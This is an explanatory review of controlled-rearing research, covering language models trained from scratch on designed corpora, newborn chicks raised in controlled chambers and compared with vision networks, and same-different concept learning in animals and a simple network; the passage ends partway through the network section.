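# Controlled Rearing of Language Models: Training from Scratch on Designed Data to Test Abstraction

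## Why researchers control what a model has seen

In controlled rearing, researchers train a language model from scratch on text whose relevant contents they know, then test it on cases the text did not contain. Biologists similarly raise newborn chicks in rooms where they have chosen every visible object. Both groups want to find out what can be learned from a given set of experiences alone.

Controlled rearing addresses a problem with ordinary tests of language models. Suppose a model trained on a large share of the public web solves a logic puzzle. It may have worked the puzzle out, or its training data may have included the same puzzle, perhaps with different names, from a forum or textbook. Researchers call the second possibility contamination, and it is hard to rule out. Ong (2024), in *GPT-ology, Computational Models, Silicon Sampling*, points out that companies often keep their training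 data secret, and that even public training sets are too large for anyone to check thoroughly. Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-3 trained on about 500 billion tokens (words, parts of words and punctuation marks), while a five-year-old has heard at most about 60 million words.

In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) measured the effect of contamination by planting test questions with their answers in the 210 billion tokens on which they trained a mid-sized model. Four copies of a question inflated the score by about one percentage point, and 144 copies inflated it by 19. At this scale, one or two copies probably do little harm, but a popular test reproduced on hundreds of web pages could do a lot. These figures come from a single training run and cover only exact copies. Near copies are harder to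 find and count.

### How a language model learns

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. *Language models and psychological sciences* describes training as hiding a piece of real text and having the network predict it. The network computes each prediction using numbers called parameters, or weights, and recent models have billions or even trillions of them. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure adjusts the parameters slightly so that the network would assign a higher probability to the tokens that actually came next.

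Most current language models are transformers. When a transformer processes a token, it can draw directly on other tokens in the passage, using learned weightings to determine which ones count. After "The keys to the cabinet", for example, "keys" can affect the choice between "is" and "are" even though "cabinet" is closer.

Training from scratch starts with random parameters, so whatever the model later gets right comes from the chosen text, the architecture and the training procedure. Fine-tuning instead starts with an already trained model and carries over what that model learned. A researcher who wants to claim that a model was never trained on a certain kind of sentence therefore has to train it from scratch.

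In-weights learning stores information in a model's parameters during training. *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (2025) gives the example of the Space Needle, which models place in Seattle. In 2022, Meng and colleagues edited a model's weights so that it placed the tower in Paris instead. In-context learning uses information in the current input without changing the parameters. Given "Cat→Gato, Dog→Perro, House→?", a model can answer "Casa" because the prompt shows that the task is translation into Spanish. The Spanish word has to come from the weights, so one answer can depend on both kinds of learning.

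### What a transfer test can show

"Abstraction" has many meanings in philosophy and psychology, but experimenters usually define it by behavior so that they can measure it. By this definition, a learner has abstracted a rule if it applies the rule to items other than those it learned from. Researchers check this with a transfer test, which uses items or combinations that were absent from training. The usual competing explanation for success is associative, meaning that the learner has stored links or values for particular items and has no representation of the relation between them.

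The two accounts often predict the same thing. In an invented example, a model trains on lines of nonsense words, each consisting of a pair, a slash and the same pair in reverse, such as "dax wug / wug dax". In this corpus, "dax" and "fep" always open the line, while "wug" and "blick" always come second. The researcher then gives the model "dax blick /", a pair it has never seen. A model that has learned to reverse pairs will continue with "blick dax". So will a model that has learned only a habit for each word, that "blick" goes straight after the slash and "dax" goes at the end. The correct answer therefore doesn't show whether the model has learned the rule or only these habits, even though the pair is new.

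If the model is now given "blick dax /", reversal produces "dax blick", while the word-by-word habits produce "blick dax" again, which is wrong. A good transfer test therefore needs more than new items. The designer has to work out what a model relying only on learned links would do, and choose items on which those links lead to the wrong answer. A failure on words that never occurred in training would be hard to interpret, because a model trained from scratch may have only random starting numbers for them.

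*No Such Thing as a General Learner* (2024) describes this kind of ambiguity in real networks, which were trained on a sample compatible with two grammatical rules, one based on how words group into phrases and the other on their linear order. Transformers seemed to learn the phrase-based rule, as did LSTMs (an older design that reads text one token at a time) with an attention mechanism. Convolutional networks and LSTMs without attention learned the linear rule. Since the sample was the same, the difference must come from the learners. A result from controlled rearing therefore always applies to a particular combination of training data and network type.

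A success shows that the training text and the learner were sufficient, but Ong argues that a failure does not show that some missing ingredient is necessary, because a more capable model may succeed without it. A model may also fail because the test makes demands beyond the ability it is meant to measure. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) takes this point from child psychology and applies it to language models, where such demands can hide what a small model knows.

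Even so, the associative account is not the default when the evidence is unclear. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, argue that the claim that models are "just next-token predictors" needs its own justification. In the invented case, an answer of "blick dax" to the turned pair would be clear justification.

### Three ways to design a corpus

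Researchers have the most control when a program generates all the text by rule, because they then know each pattern and how often it occurs. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) notes that artificial grammars can also produce combinations of features that are rare in the world's languages or absent from them. Generated text is less realistic, though. Ordinary text has uneven word frequencies, ambiguity and many incidental facts, and a rule that a network learns easily from clean data may be much harder to learn from a newspaper. The same study tries a compromise, taking its meanings from natural text and expressing them through invented grammars.

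Researchers can also have another language model write the corpus. In *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?*, Feng, Goodman and Frank (2024) had GPT-4 write about 29 million words of conversation involving children, with vocabulary suited to each age. These dialogues read more like real speech than a rule-based program's output would. But GPT-4 was itself trained on a vast body of text, so its dialogues may carry patterns that nobody specified.

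Researchers can also start from natural text and remove chosen material, such as every sentence that uses one grammatical construction. Almost everything else stays the same, so the findings apply to something close to real English. However, researchers can't be certain exactly what they have removed, because the search for those sentences can make mistakes and each deleted sentence takes other words and patterns with it. Related constructions also remain, and they can supply indirect evidence for the missing one. Researchers sometimes want this, but it means a model may have evidence about a construction it never saw.

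In the remaining design, researchers train the model only on text within a boundary, such as a language, a reading level or a publication date. *Dango* (2026) describes a model meant to learn only Japanese at first, so that researchers can study how it then acquires a second language. Filtering out English removed 30 percent of the documents, and a second pass removed English-heavy lines from the rest. The model then trained on 100 billion tokens, far more than anyone could check by hand. A boundary can exclude a whole area of knowledge without anyone having to list its contents. But researchers control little of what is inside the boundary, and the excluded text usually differs from the included text in topic and style as well as in the property being studied.

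All three designs tend to use small models, partly because larger ones take more computing to train. For *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) trained 114 models, which was feasible because each had 97 million parameters and took about 21 hours on a single graphics processor. One way to work at larger scale is to run several experiments inside a single training run. Bordt and Pawelczyk ran ten this way, altering 1.8 percent of the text in total, and found that the experiments barely interfered with one another.

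Small models can lack the ability that researchers want to study. *Unpacking Let Alone* (2025) tested small models on the expression "let alone", as in "he can't walk, let alone run". The models had trained on BabyLM, a shared corpus built to approximate the language a child receives. They showed some grasp of the expression's form but scored only 4.9 percent on its meaning. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, whose training text outsiders cannot inspect, scored 94.0 percent on a reworded version of the task.

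### Where the phrase comes from

Papers on language models usually credit the term "controlled rearing" to Michael Frank, a psychologist at Stanford, or to Misra and Mahowald. Feng and colleagues, including Frank, define it as manipulating data while holding the model constant. They attribute the term to Frank's 2023 commentary. *Openly accessible LLMs can help us to understand human cognition* proposed using open models as a "model system" for studying how language and reasoning emerge, roughly as geneticists use fruit flies. Feng and colleagues trace the practice to work by Morten Christiansen and Nick Chater in 1999.

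Other papers cite a different article for the phrase. *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization* (Wang, Shi and Misra, 2026) cites Frank's piece on the data gap, but the phrase does not occur there. Frank's piece recommends something closer to the opposite approach, praising the BabyLM challenge, a competition that holds the data constant and compares learning architectures.

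Misra and Mahowald use the phrase "controlled rearing" once, in quotation marks, in their conclusion. They give no source for it and do not cite Frank. Their experiment, which removed a rare construction from English text, seems to have shaped what people now mean by the phrase more than their wording did. *A systematic framework for generating novel experimental hypotheses from language models* (2024) cites them for the term, gives "filtered corpus training" as another name, and describes the method as removing or modifying specific constructions. Feng and colleagues define it more broadly, including generated and bounded corpora as well.

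### The checks a sound study needs

Besides a known corpus, a study needs a control model with the same architecture and training procedure but without the restriction under test. For *Dango*, the control was trained on the unfiltered Japanese part of the same source collection. When the restriction removes text, the restricted model may do worse simply because it has less to learn from. To address this, Wang and colleagues compared two edited corpora, one without the uses of a verb that mattered to their hypothesis and one without an equal number of other uses of that verb.

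Matching matters just as much when the corpora come from different sources. In *Different Corpora, Different Skills?* (2026), models trained on BabyLM text judged grammar better than models trained on a Britannica corpus, but they had also processed more tokens. The researchers retrained the BabyLM models with training steps capped to match. The retrained models still led on the main grammar test in all four pairs, by 5.5 to 7.5 points. The Britannica models kept their lead in tracking entities in three of the four pairs. The match was not perfect, because the number of distinct tokens still differed.

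Each comparison also needs several random seeds. A seed fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the starting parameters and often the order of the data, and runs that differ only in their seed can give different scores. Feng and colleagues trained one type of network on child-directed speech, on GPT-4's dialogues and on Wikipedia. Averaged over three seeds, the grammar scores were 78.3, 78.5 and 78.2 percent. The standard deviations were 0.5 to 0.8 points, so a single run on each corpus could have ranked the three in almost any order.

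Researchers then search the training data for leakage, meaning material that was supposed to be gone. Automatic filters miss some of it, and only checking by hand shows how much. Misra and Mahowald's first search pattern caught 29 of the 49 target phrases in a hand-labeled sample. After two revisions, it caught 17 of 18 in a new one. A complete search is rarely possible with bounded corpora, and the training text of *Dango* may still contain some short English phrases, such as everyday words and proper names.

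The test must also be impossible to pass with shortcuts. In *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) warn that models can be right for the wrong reasons, and note that a program that only counts short runs of words does fairly well on parts of a standard grammar test. Running such a program on the new test is an easy precaution, since a high score would show that counting short runs of words is enough to do well.

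Researchers should be equally suspicious of a high score after removal. *Under the Influence* (2026) compared models trained on full text with models trained on text filtered to remove a grammatical phenomenon. With the larger training sets, accuracy fell to chance or below for three of the four phenomena. The exception was the rule that permits "there are many cats" but not "there are all cats". Examples missed by the filter, indirect evidence from related sentences, or a giveaway in the test items could explain that result, and researchers can't tell which from the score alone.

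A low score can also mislead if the model could not have learned the pattern even from the full text. Before removing any sentences, Wang and colleagues therefore confirmed that models trained on the unedited corpus preferred sentences like "Tommy made Mary laugh" to "Tommy laughed Mary".

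## Newborn chicks and networks raised on the same images

Justin Wood and Samantha Wood of Indiana University raise newborn chicks under conditions almost as strictly controlled as a designed corpus. With colleagues, they have also trained neural networks on simulated versions of what the chicks saw. These networks learn from images and have no language. But because chicks and networks can be raised and tested in much the same way, researchers can ask whether learners with similar scores have learned similarly.

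### Inside the chamber

The eggs incubate in darkness so that no light reaches the chicks through their shells. After the chicks hatch, researchers wearing night-vision goggles carry each one to its own chamber, a box 66 centimeters long and 42 wide with a computer monitor at each end and no solid objects inside. *A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition* (Wood and Wood, 2015) describes the chamber in detail. The researchers feed the chicks grain, in transparent troughs, because a heap of grain doesn't keep a fixed shape as a solid object does.

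For the first week, the monitors show a single virtual object, which changes ends every two hours. The chick imprints on it, meaning that it becomes attached to the object and tries to stay close, as it normally would with a hen. (Ducklings can even imprint on a relation between objects.)

In the second week, the researchers give each chick a choice between two monitors. One shows the imprinted object, usually from an angle the chick has never seen, and the other shows an unfamiliar object. Ceiling cameras record the chick's position nine times a second, and software adds up the time it spends beside each monitor. A trial counts as correct if the chick spends more time beside the imprinted object, so a chick with no preference would be correct about 50 percent of the time.

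The unfamiliar object is similar in size and color to the chick's own object, and it always appears from the angle at which the chick knew its own. Its image is therefore usually closer than the familiar object's to what the chick grew up seeing. A chick that approached the most similar image would tend to choose wrongly, just as the word-by-word habits in the "dax wug" example give the wrong answer once the pair is reversed.

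Few other animals would suit this method. Monkeys, rats and pigeons need parental care, and a parent is an object that the newborn sees from many angles. Raising a human baby this way would be unethical. A chick can walk on its first day and needs no parent. It also needs no training for the test, because imprinting gives it a reason to choose. Chicks soon stop imprinting, so researchers can then run more than a hundred trials without much changing what the chick has learned. Wood and Wood also argue that the results bear on human vision, since birds and mammals process sensory information with similar circuits, but the chick experiments don't test this claim.

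### Three images and a line drawing

In the 2015 experiment, ten chicks saw only three images of one object: a front view and views turned 15 degrees to either side. The images changed once a second, so the object jumped from one position to the next. The researchers then tested each chick 189 times with views turned or tilted by up to 60 degrees. The chicks were correct on 59 percent of trials. Six did better than chance, or five if the familiar views are left out. All ten had imprinted on the object, so indifference to it doesn't explain the other chicks' low scores.

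A score of 59 percent is not far above chance, but simple image matching would have done much worse. Wood and Wood calculated which object a learner would choose if it compared images pixel by pixel or through a standard model of the first visual area in the mammalian cortex. The pixel comparison was right for 20 percent of the views and the cortex model for 28 percent. The chicks still favored the imprinted object when it appeared from its familiar angle, so they weren't beating chance by preferring whatever looked least familiar. Their scores stayed level through the week of testing, so they weren't learning the answers during the tests. It remains unclear what they had learned to recognize, which could have been one distinctive part of the object rather than its whole shape.

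Chicks did better in an earlier experiment that Justin Wood published in 2013. They had seen 72 images of an object turning smoothly through 60 degrees. The experiments differed in the number of images, the range of views and the smoothness, so comparing them can't show which of these helped.

Wood and Wood (2024) varied the kind of image in *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features*. Twelve chicks grew up with a moving line drawing of an object, and eleven with the same object complete with color, texture and shading. All eleven recognized their object from new angles. The line-drawing group as a whole did not score reliably above chance, despite more than 100 hours with the drawing. But four of its twelve chicks beat chance, and so did the six raised with one of the two objects, taken as a group. The paper's conclusion that the chicks "failed to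 develop object recognition" is therefore a little too strong for this first experiment.

The result was clearer when the object turned through a full circle during rearing. All ten chicks raised with surfaces then recognized their object from new angles, compared with one of the ten raised with drawings. But in both experiments the chicks raised with drawings had imprinted less strongly, which could have lowered their scores regardless of what they could recognize. A third experiment used flat red shapes, either filled in or in outline, and the two groups imprinted about equally. Eight of the 12 chicks raised with filled shapes preferred the familiar shapes to new ones, compared with one of the ten raised with outlines. Weaker imprinting is therefore unlikely to explain all of the difference between surfaces and drawings.

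Two doubts remain. The data for chicks raised with surfaces came from earlier experiments, so the groups were not raised at the same time. Wood and Wood acknowledge that a chick that prefers neither object may still be able to tell them apart.

### Simulated chambers

To give a network similar visual experience, the researchers rebuild the chamber in a video game engine. A virtual agent moves around the chamber with a camera on its head, and the network trains from scratch on the camera's images alone, without labels.

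Lee, Gujarathi and Wood (2021), in *Controlled-rearing studies of newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, recreated the four versions of the 2013 chick experiment and trained convolutional networks on 10,000 images from each. These networks apply the same small feature detectors across the whole image and combine the results over successive layers. The chicks had scored 79 percent on familiar views and 69 percent on new ones. The networks that learned by matching altered copies of the same image scored about as well as the chicks or better.

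Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, moved to vision transformers and 80,000 images per condition. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and learns which patches to relate to one another, so its design assumes less than a convolutional network's about how images are laid out. Training adjusted the network so that frames within about 300 milliseconds of each other produced similar internal activity and other frames produced different activity. The transformers did about as well as the chicks, and convolutional networks trained the same way did better.

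Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024) made the largest comparison in *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, using the data from all 35 chicks in the 2013 experiment. They trained convolutional networks with five label-free methods on 10,000 images each, and the scores ranged from 68.5 to 82.6 percent. They also replaced the chamber images, which showed one object in a white box, with the same number of images from cameras that people had worn in everyday surroundings. Some networks then did better on the test and some worse, but the scores were broadly similar.

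Pandey and colleagues use such results to argue against the common belief that networks need far more data than animals. They estimate that a newborn takes in ten images a second, or about 430,000 on its first day if it sleeps half the time. On that estimate, 80,000 images amount to about four hours. The conversion is rough, as they admit, and training went through the images 100 times.

### What the decoder adds

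These networks can't walk to a monitor, so once training ends, the researchers freeze the weights and attach a decoder, a simple classifier that learns to identify the object in the picture from the network's internal activity. Language model researchers call this kind of classifier a probe.

The decoder doesn't change the network, but it is trained on labeled images from the test phase. In the standard version, it learns from images of both objects across 11 of the 12 viewpoint ranges and is then scored on the twelfth. A chick gets no labels, and before the tests it has never seen the unfamiliar object, or its own object from most angles.

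Pandey and colleagues reply that the decoder only measures information that the network already makes easy to read. That is reasonable, but such information can be present before the network has learned anything. They checked this by attaching decoders to convolutional networks with random weights:

| Convolutional network | Score before training | Score after training |
|---|---|---|
| 4 layers | 52.5% | 77.2% |
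| 10 layers | 60.1% | 88.9% |
| 34 layers | 76.1% | 80.3% |

The 34-layer network therefore beat the chicks' 69 percent on new views before it had trained on any images. A score close to the chicks' is weak evidence of learning unless researchers also report the score before training. The smaller networks improved a lot with training, so they clearly did learn something useful. The chicks' and networks' percentages also measure different things, because a chick's score is the share of trials on which it preferred its imprinted object, while a decoder's is the share of single images it classified correctly.

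Pandey and colleagues also tried stricter decoders. One learned from a single range of views and still did well above chance, although it had labeled examples of both objects. Another had no labels and trained only on the images the network had trained on. It learned to reconstruct each image from the network's activity, and the network counted as recognizing the imprinted object if the reconstructions had smaller errors for that object than for the other one. The convolutional network and three of the four sizes of transformer met this criterion. This test comes closest to the chick's situation, but the effect was small. For the convolutional network, the reported statistics imply a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation.

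Without a decoder, however, the artificial agents did much worse than the chicks. Pak, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition*, trained 312 agents that moved around the virtual chamber by themselves. The test, as with the chicks, measured how much time they spent near each of two monitors. Only 37 percent of the agents imprinted, while every chick did. Just 5 percent recognized their object from new views, compared with 87 percent of the chicks. Another 21 percent favored the unfamiliar object, whose image was closer to what they had seen before. Agents with the same design and surroundings also behaved very differently from one another, whereas most chicks behaved alike.

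These agents had small visual networks, and their training rewarded them for finding novel views, which seems poorly suited to producing attachment to a familiar object. Better agents might close much of the gap. But the result suggests that a network can contain information that a decoder can read but the agent cannot act on. Pak and colleagues suspect that the problem lies in the parts that handle memory, decisions and action, because similar visual networks had learned usable features in the same chambers.

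### Training on activity from before birth

Chicks have some visual activity before they hatch. In many animals, waves of spontaneous activity sweep across the retina before the eyes open. *Transformers Self-Organize Like Newborn Visual Systems When Trained in Prenatal Worlds* (Pandey, Wood and Wood, January 2026) tested what a network could learn from such waves alone. The researchers trained transformers with 23 to 36 million parameters on up to 160,000 images from a simulator with settings for chicks, again using the time-based method.

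The researchers looked for three features that neuroscientists have described in newborn visual systems. To test for sensitivity to edges, they showed each network lines at ten orientations and compared its activity with a handwritten template in which similarity halves with every 10-degree step. After training, the early layers fit this template much better than before. To test for sensitivity to shape, they used objects in four shapes and four colors. Untrained networks grouped the objects by color, while the later layers of trained ones grouped them by shape. Finally, the area of the image that affects a given unit grew from layer to layer, as it does in the brain. None of this happened when the researchers scrambled the order of the wave images.

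From these measurements, Pandey and colleagues conclude that brains and transformers "learn in common ways", and that there is no need to give genes a central role in organizing the visual system. The evidence doesn't establish this, because the comparison included no recordings from newborn brains, and the descriptions they cite come largely from cats, monkeys and human infants, although the simulated waves were a chick's. They also point out that convolutional networks have edge detectors and widening areas before any training, because engineers built that structure in. So a visual system can have this organization without learning it.

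The study shows that a general-purpose learner can acquire the organization from wave-like input in its natural order, but not whether a brain acquires it that way. Genes also helped build the retina that produces the waves.

### How rearing a chick differs from training a network

Chicks seem to hatch with expectations that experience doesn't easily change. In *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (2024), Wood, Ullman and colleagues raised four chicks in a virtual world where an object that went behind one of two screens always came out from behind the same screen. For four other chicks, it always came out from behind the opposite one. Both patterns were equally predictable, and the chicks saw thousands of examples. The sample was small, but when the object then stayed hidden, all eight chicks spent more of the first minute beside the screen it had gone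 behind.

In another experiment by the same group, all eight chicks looked for the object behind the correct screen, even though they had never seen one object pass behind another. Wood and colleagues suggest that retinal waves, which move as connected shapes along continuous paths, prepare the brain to expect objects to move the same way. They speculate that parts of the brain then stop changing. Whatever the cause, experience after hatching can't be the only source of what a chick knows. A network trained from scratch starts without this preparation, although its architecture can partly substitute for it, as the untrained 34-layer network showed.

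Chicks also choose where to look, so two chicks in identical chambers will have different experiences. In the simulations, the researchers made these choices. The virtual agent in the 2024 study kept its gaze on the object as it crossed the chamber, and Lee and colleagues deleted every image that didn't contain the object, so the networks didn't have to learn where to look. The chicks and networks had "the same data" only in the sense that their surroundings matched. Researchers can match the input to two language models much more closely, by giving them identical text in the same order.

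Researchers can also copy a network, retrain it with a single change, and inspect its internal activity at any stage, whereas a chick can be raised only once. In *Computational origins of shape perception*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2025) trained transformers on simulated chick views, and the networks changed from grouping objects by color to grouping them by shape. When the researchers repeated the training but limited where the agent could move or look, the change no longer occurred. An equivalent experiment on chicks would mean restraining newborn animals for days.

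### Does the same score mean the same kind of learning?

In the 2024 comparison, Pandey and colleagues looked beyond average scores and checked whether networks and chicks found the same views difficult. Almost all the networks trained by the time-based method, including the convolutional ones, matched the chicks' pattern across the 12 ranges of view at least as well as a typical chick did. This is better evidence of similarity than matching averages, because two learners can both score 70 percent while failing on different views. But some views may be hard for any learner. In the three-image experiment, for instance, chicks did worse when less of the object was visible.

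Line drawings are a harder test because the chicks largely failed with them. In *Common visual learning constraints in transformers and newborn brains* (2024), Pandey, Wood and Wood trained both kinds of network with the time-based method. The transformers learned to recognize normal objects but failed with line drawings, as the chicks had. The convolutional networks succeeded with both. Yet convolutional networks trained this way had matched the chicks' scores and pattern of errors with normal objects. So in at least this case, getting the same score from the same data did not mean learning in the same way.

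Pandey, Wood and Wood take the result as a sign that transformers are accurate models of how chicks learn to see. It does favor transformers over convolutional networks. But chicks and transformers that match on two tests may differ on a third, and an obvious one to try is a world in which objects switch screens out of sight. The shared failure could also have different causes in chicks and networks. Some of the chicks had imprinted only weakly on the drawings, and nothing comparable could have affected a network scored by a decoder. The 2024 comparison lists the unknown extent of "algorithmic equivalence" between chicks and networks as a limitation.

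The matching scores support the narrower conclusion that views of one object contain enough information for a general-purpose learner to recognize it from new angles. This undercuts Justin Wood's 2013 argument that chicks must hatch with object recognition machinery already in place because they learn so quickly from so little. Wood and colleagues now propose that chicks hatch with a general ability to learn from how images change over time. The network results show only that chicks could have learned this way.

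## Same or different in animals and trained networks

Judging that two things are the same depends only on how they relate, whereas a chick that recognizes its object from a new angle still depends on what the object looks like. A pair of red cubes looks nothing like a pair of harbor photographs, but the two items in each pair can still match. Psychologists have therefore long used sameness as a simple test of abstraction, and researchers now train neural networks on it too.

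Results conflict for both animals and networks. Pigeons fail to apply what they learned to new pictures in some experiments and do as well as monkeys in others. Day-old ducklings seem to succeed after 25 minutes of experience. Networks trained from scratch score anywhere from chance to nearly perfect. Differences in the number of training items, or in how the learner changes during training, might explain much of the conflict.

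### Two tasks and three ways to solve them

In a same-different task, an animal sees two items and makes one response if they match and another if they don't. In matching-to-sample, it sees a sample and two comparison items, and earns food by choosing the one that matches the sample.

Colombo and Scarf (2020), in *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?*, describe three ways to solve matching-to-sample. Suppose a pigeon trains with a circle and a vertical line. With the sample in the middle and a comparison on each side, there are only four possible displays, so the pigeon could memorize each display as a whole picture and whether to peck left or right. It could instead learn to choose the circle when the sample is a circle and the line when the sample is a line. Or it could learn to choose whatever matches the sample. All three strategies earn as much food in training,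 but only the third helps when the items are new.

The new items must also look unlike the old ones. In one early experiment, pigeons trained on red and green did fairly well with yellow and blue. But pigeons tend to treat yellow as similar to red and blue as similar to green, so the associations they had already learned could have produced the right answers. Poor transfer can also be misleading. Zentall (2021), in *[24] Revisited*, points out that pigeons are wary of anything new, and that this wariness alone could lower their accuracy.

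Zentall describes an experiment that avoids the problem by using only familiar colors. Some pigeons learned to choose the color that matched the sample, and others the color that did not. The researchers then replaced one of the choices with a familiar color that had never appeared with that sample. For pigeons trained to choose the nonmatching color, accuracy changed little when that color was replaced but fell sharply when the matching color was replaced. These birds had apparently been finding the match and avoiding it. They could also have done this with separate habits, such as "after red, avoid red", so the experiment shows that matches mattered to the birds but not that they had a rule for any color.

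### How many pictures an animal needs

The main variable in Anthony Wright and Jeffrey Katz's experiments with monkeys and pigeons was the number of training pictures. The animals began with eight pictures, which make 64 ordered pairs, eight "same" and 56 "different". Once the animals had learned these, the researchers tested them on new pictures, doubled the training set and repeated the cycle. Wright and Kelly (2017) summarize the results in *Comparative approaches to same/different abstract-concept learning*. After training on eight pictures, both species scored 50 percent on new ones, which is chance. As the training set grew, their scores on new pictures rose until they matched their scores on the training pictures, at 80 to 85 percent. Monkeys reached that point with 128 pictures and pigeons with 256.

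More practice doesn't explain the improvement. Katz and Wright kept some pigeons on the original eight pictures for as long as the others trained, and those birds never transferred. A larger set might still help by making a new picture more likely to resemble an old one, but the training times fit learning a relation better than memorizing pairs. An animal that memorized pairs would have far more to learn as the set grew, since 128 pictures make 16,384 pairs, yet all the species needed fewer trials for the later sets than the 3,000 to 4,000 they had needed for the first eight pictures.

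However, the thresholds of 128 and 256 are not fixed for the species. Nakamura, Wright and colleagues, in *Concept Learning Carryover Effects From the Initial Training Set in Pigeons*, started three groups of pigeons on 32, 64 or 1,024 pictures. The birds that started with 32 learned the task as quickly as earlier birds that had started with eight, and they transferred better than those birds did after training on 32. Starting with very few pictures may encourage pigeons to memorize, and the habit may persist. The pigeons' threshold of 256 could therefore be partly due to starting with eight.

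Crows and their relatives did better from the beginning. Wright and Kelly report that Clark's nutcrackers, which store thousands of pine seeds and find them again months later, scored 66 percent on new pictures after training on only eight. Magpies, which rely much less on stored food, performed almost identically, which counts against the researchers' suspicion that storing food had prepared the nutcrackers for the task. After training on 128 pictures, both species did as well on new pictures as on the training pictures, as the monkeys had.

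Small changes in procedure can matter as much as the number of pictures. In a matching-to-sample experiment by Wright, pigeons trained with three items transferred fully if they had to peck the sample 20 times before the comparisons appeared. Pigeons that pecked it once or not at all did not transfer. Colombo and Scarf suggest that repeated pecking separates the sample from the rest of the display, so the bird is less likely to memorize the whole arrangement. In a later experiment, 20 pecks were enough with three training items, which produce 12 possible displays, but not with two, which produce four. Even with three items, the pigeons transferred to a new color and a new shape but not to two new shapes. Monkeys showed the same pattern.

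### Sameness or variety?

Some animals may succeed on same-different tasks without comparing items. Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli argued in 2008 that animals have no true concept of sameness and rely on perceptual shortcuts, such as judging how varied a display looks (cited in Tong and Pehlevan, 2025, *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*).

The objection applies most clearly to experiments with large arrays. Michael Young and Edward Wasserman trained pigeons to distinguish 16 identical icons from 16 different ones. The entropy of such a display, a measure of its variety, is zero bits when the icons are identical and four bits when they all differ. A pigeon could learn to peck one button for high variety and another for low. This strategy would still work with new icons, because the displays would have the same two entropy values.

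Two different icons have an entropy of only one bit, much closer to zero than to four. A pigeon that relies on variety should therefore have trouble with pairs, and in follow-up experiments the birds either performed at chance or treated pairs of different icons as "same". Monkeys can have similar trouble. Truppa, Piano Mortari and colleagues (2011), in *Same/Different Concept Learning by Capuchin Monkeys in Matching-to-Sample Tasks*, gave five capuchins a harder task, in which they matched a pair of identical icons to another identical pair, or a mixed pair to another mixed pair. After 9,600 trials with a set of 288 pairs, every monkey was still only about 49 percent correct. Success with new displays came only after the researchers put more icons in each one.

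The pigeons and monkeys in Wright and Katz's experiments learned from displays of two pictures, so they can't have needed a large contrast in variety. But a learner sensitive enough to variety would still get every answer right without judging how the two items relate, because a pair of identical items always has zero entropy and a pair of different items always has one bit.

### The duckling experiment

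Martinho and Kacelnik (2016), in *Ducklings imprint on the relational concept of "same or different"*, tested sameness without food rewards or long training. Newly hatched mallards watched two objects move around a circular arena for 25 minutes. The objects were identical for half the ducklings and different for the other half. After 30 minutes in the dark, each duckling had ten minutes to follow either of two new pairs, one of identical objects and one of different objects. In one experiment the objects were all red and varied in shape, so a duckling imprinted on two spheres might have to choose between a pair of pyramids and a cube paired with a cuboid. In the other, the objects were all spheres and varied in color.

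Life Lines' *Study suggests ducklings understand same vs different* reports that 32 of 47 ducklings in the shape experiment and 45 of 66 in the color experiment preferred the pair with the relation they had imprinted on. The total, which Vice also reported, is 77 of 113, or 68 percent. The University of Oxford's *Bird-brained?* (2016) rounded this up to "about three-quarters". Live Science's *These Ducks Aren't Lame* put the number of ducklings tested at 152, so the other 39 presumably showed no preference or didn't follow either pair. If so, about half of all the ducklings followed the imprinted relation and about a quarter followed the opposite one.

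*Science* published two critical comments in 2017. Hupé (2017), in *Comment on "Ducklings imprint on the relational concept of 'same or different'"*, argued that a statistically more robust analysis cast doubt on the conclusions. Gizmodo reported that his analysis made the results look much more compatible with chance. In the other comment, Jan Langbein and Birger Puppe argued that many ducklings had moved at random, so their approaches revealed no real preference. Martinho told Gizmodo that he and Kacelnik remained confident in the results, and that the comments would influence a planned repeat of the experiment.

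Langbein and Puppe's point is a good reason not to credit any particular duckling with a concept, since a bird that approached one pair slightly more often counts as much as one that never left it. But random movement should push the total toward half, and the total was 68 percent. If all 113 ducklings had chosen at random, a total of 77 or more would occur about once in 10,000 experiments. An inborn preference for mixed pairs wouldn't explain the result either, because it would raise one group's score and lower the other's. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the simple count, unless the scoring or the choice of which ducklings to count introduced a bias. Still, the effect is modest and needs independent replication.

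Ducklings that seem to respond to sameness may be responding to symmetry or variety, as Martinho-Truswell, McGregor and Kacelnik (2019) acknowledge in *Ducklings imprint on chromatic heterogeneity*. They imprinted 12 ducklings on cubes with many-colored faces and 12 on cubes of a single color, and left 12 unimprinted. In the first test, ten of the 12 ducklings in the many-colored group preferred a new many-colored cube. The single-color group did not differ reliably from the unimprinted ducklings. By the fifth test, the many-colored group had lost its preference, perhaps because the ducklings were still imprinting on whatever they saw. The experiment used single cubes, so it didn't repeat the original, but it shows that young ducklings can learn to prefer variety without a pair of objects to compare.

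### Sameness in a network of four units

Tong and Pehlevan studied a network simple enough to analyze mathematically. Each item, which they call a symbol, is a list of *d* random numbers. The network receives two lists joined end to end, and should answer "same" if the second is a copy of the first. It trains on pairs drawn from a fixed stock of *L* symbols, and the researchers then test it on newly drawn symbols. The network computes

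f(x) = (1 / (γ√d)) × Σ aᵢ φ(wᵢ · x)

Here x is the joined list. Each hidden unit multiplies the numbers in x by its weights wᵢ and adds up the results, and φ turns any negative total into zero. The readout aᵢ sets how much the unit counts toward "same" if aᵢ is positive, or toward "different" if it is negative. Σ adds up these contributions. The network answers "same" if f is above zero and "different" if it is below. The fraction at the front doesn't change the answer, but γ affects training.

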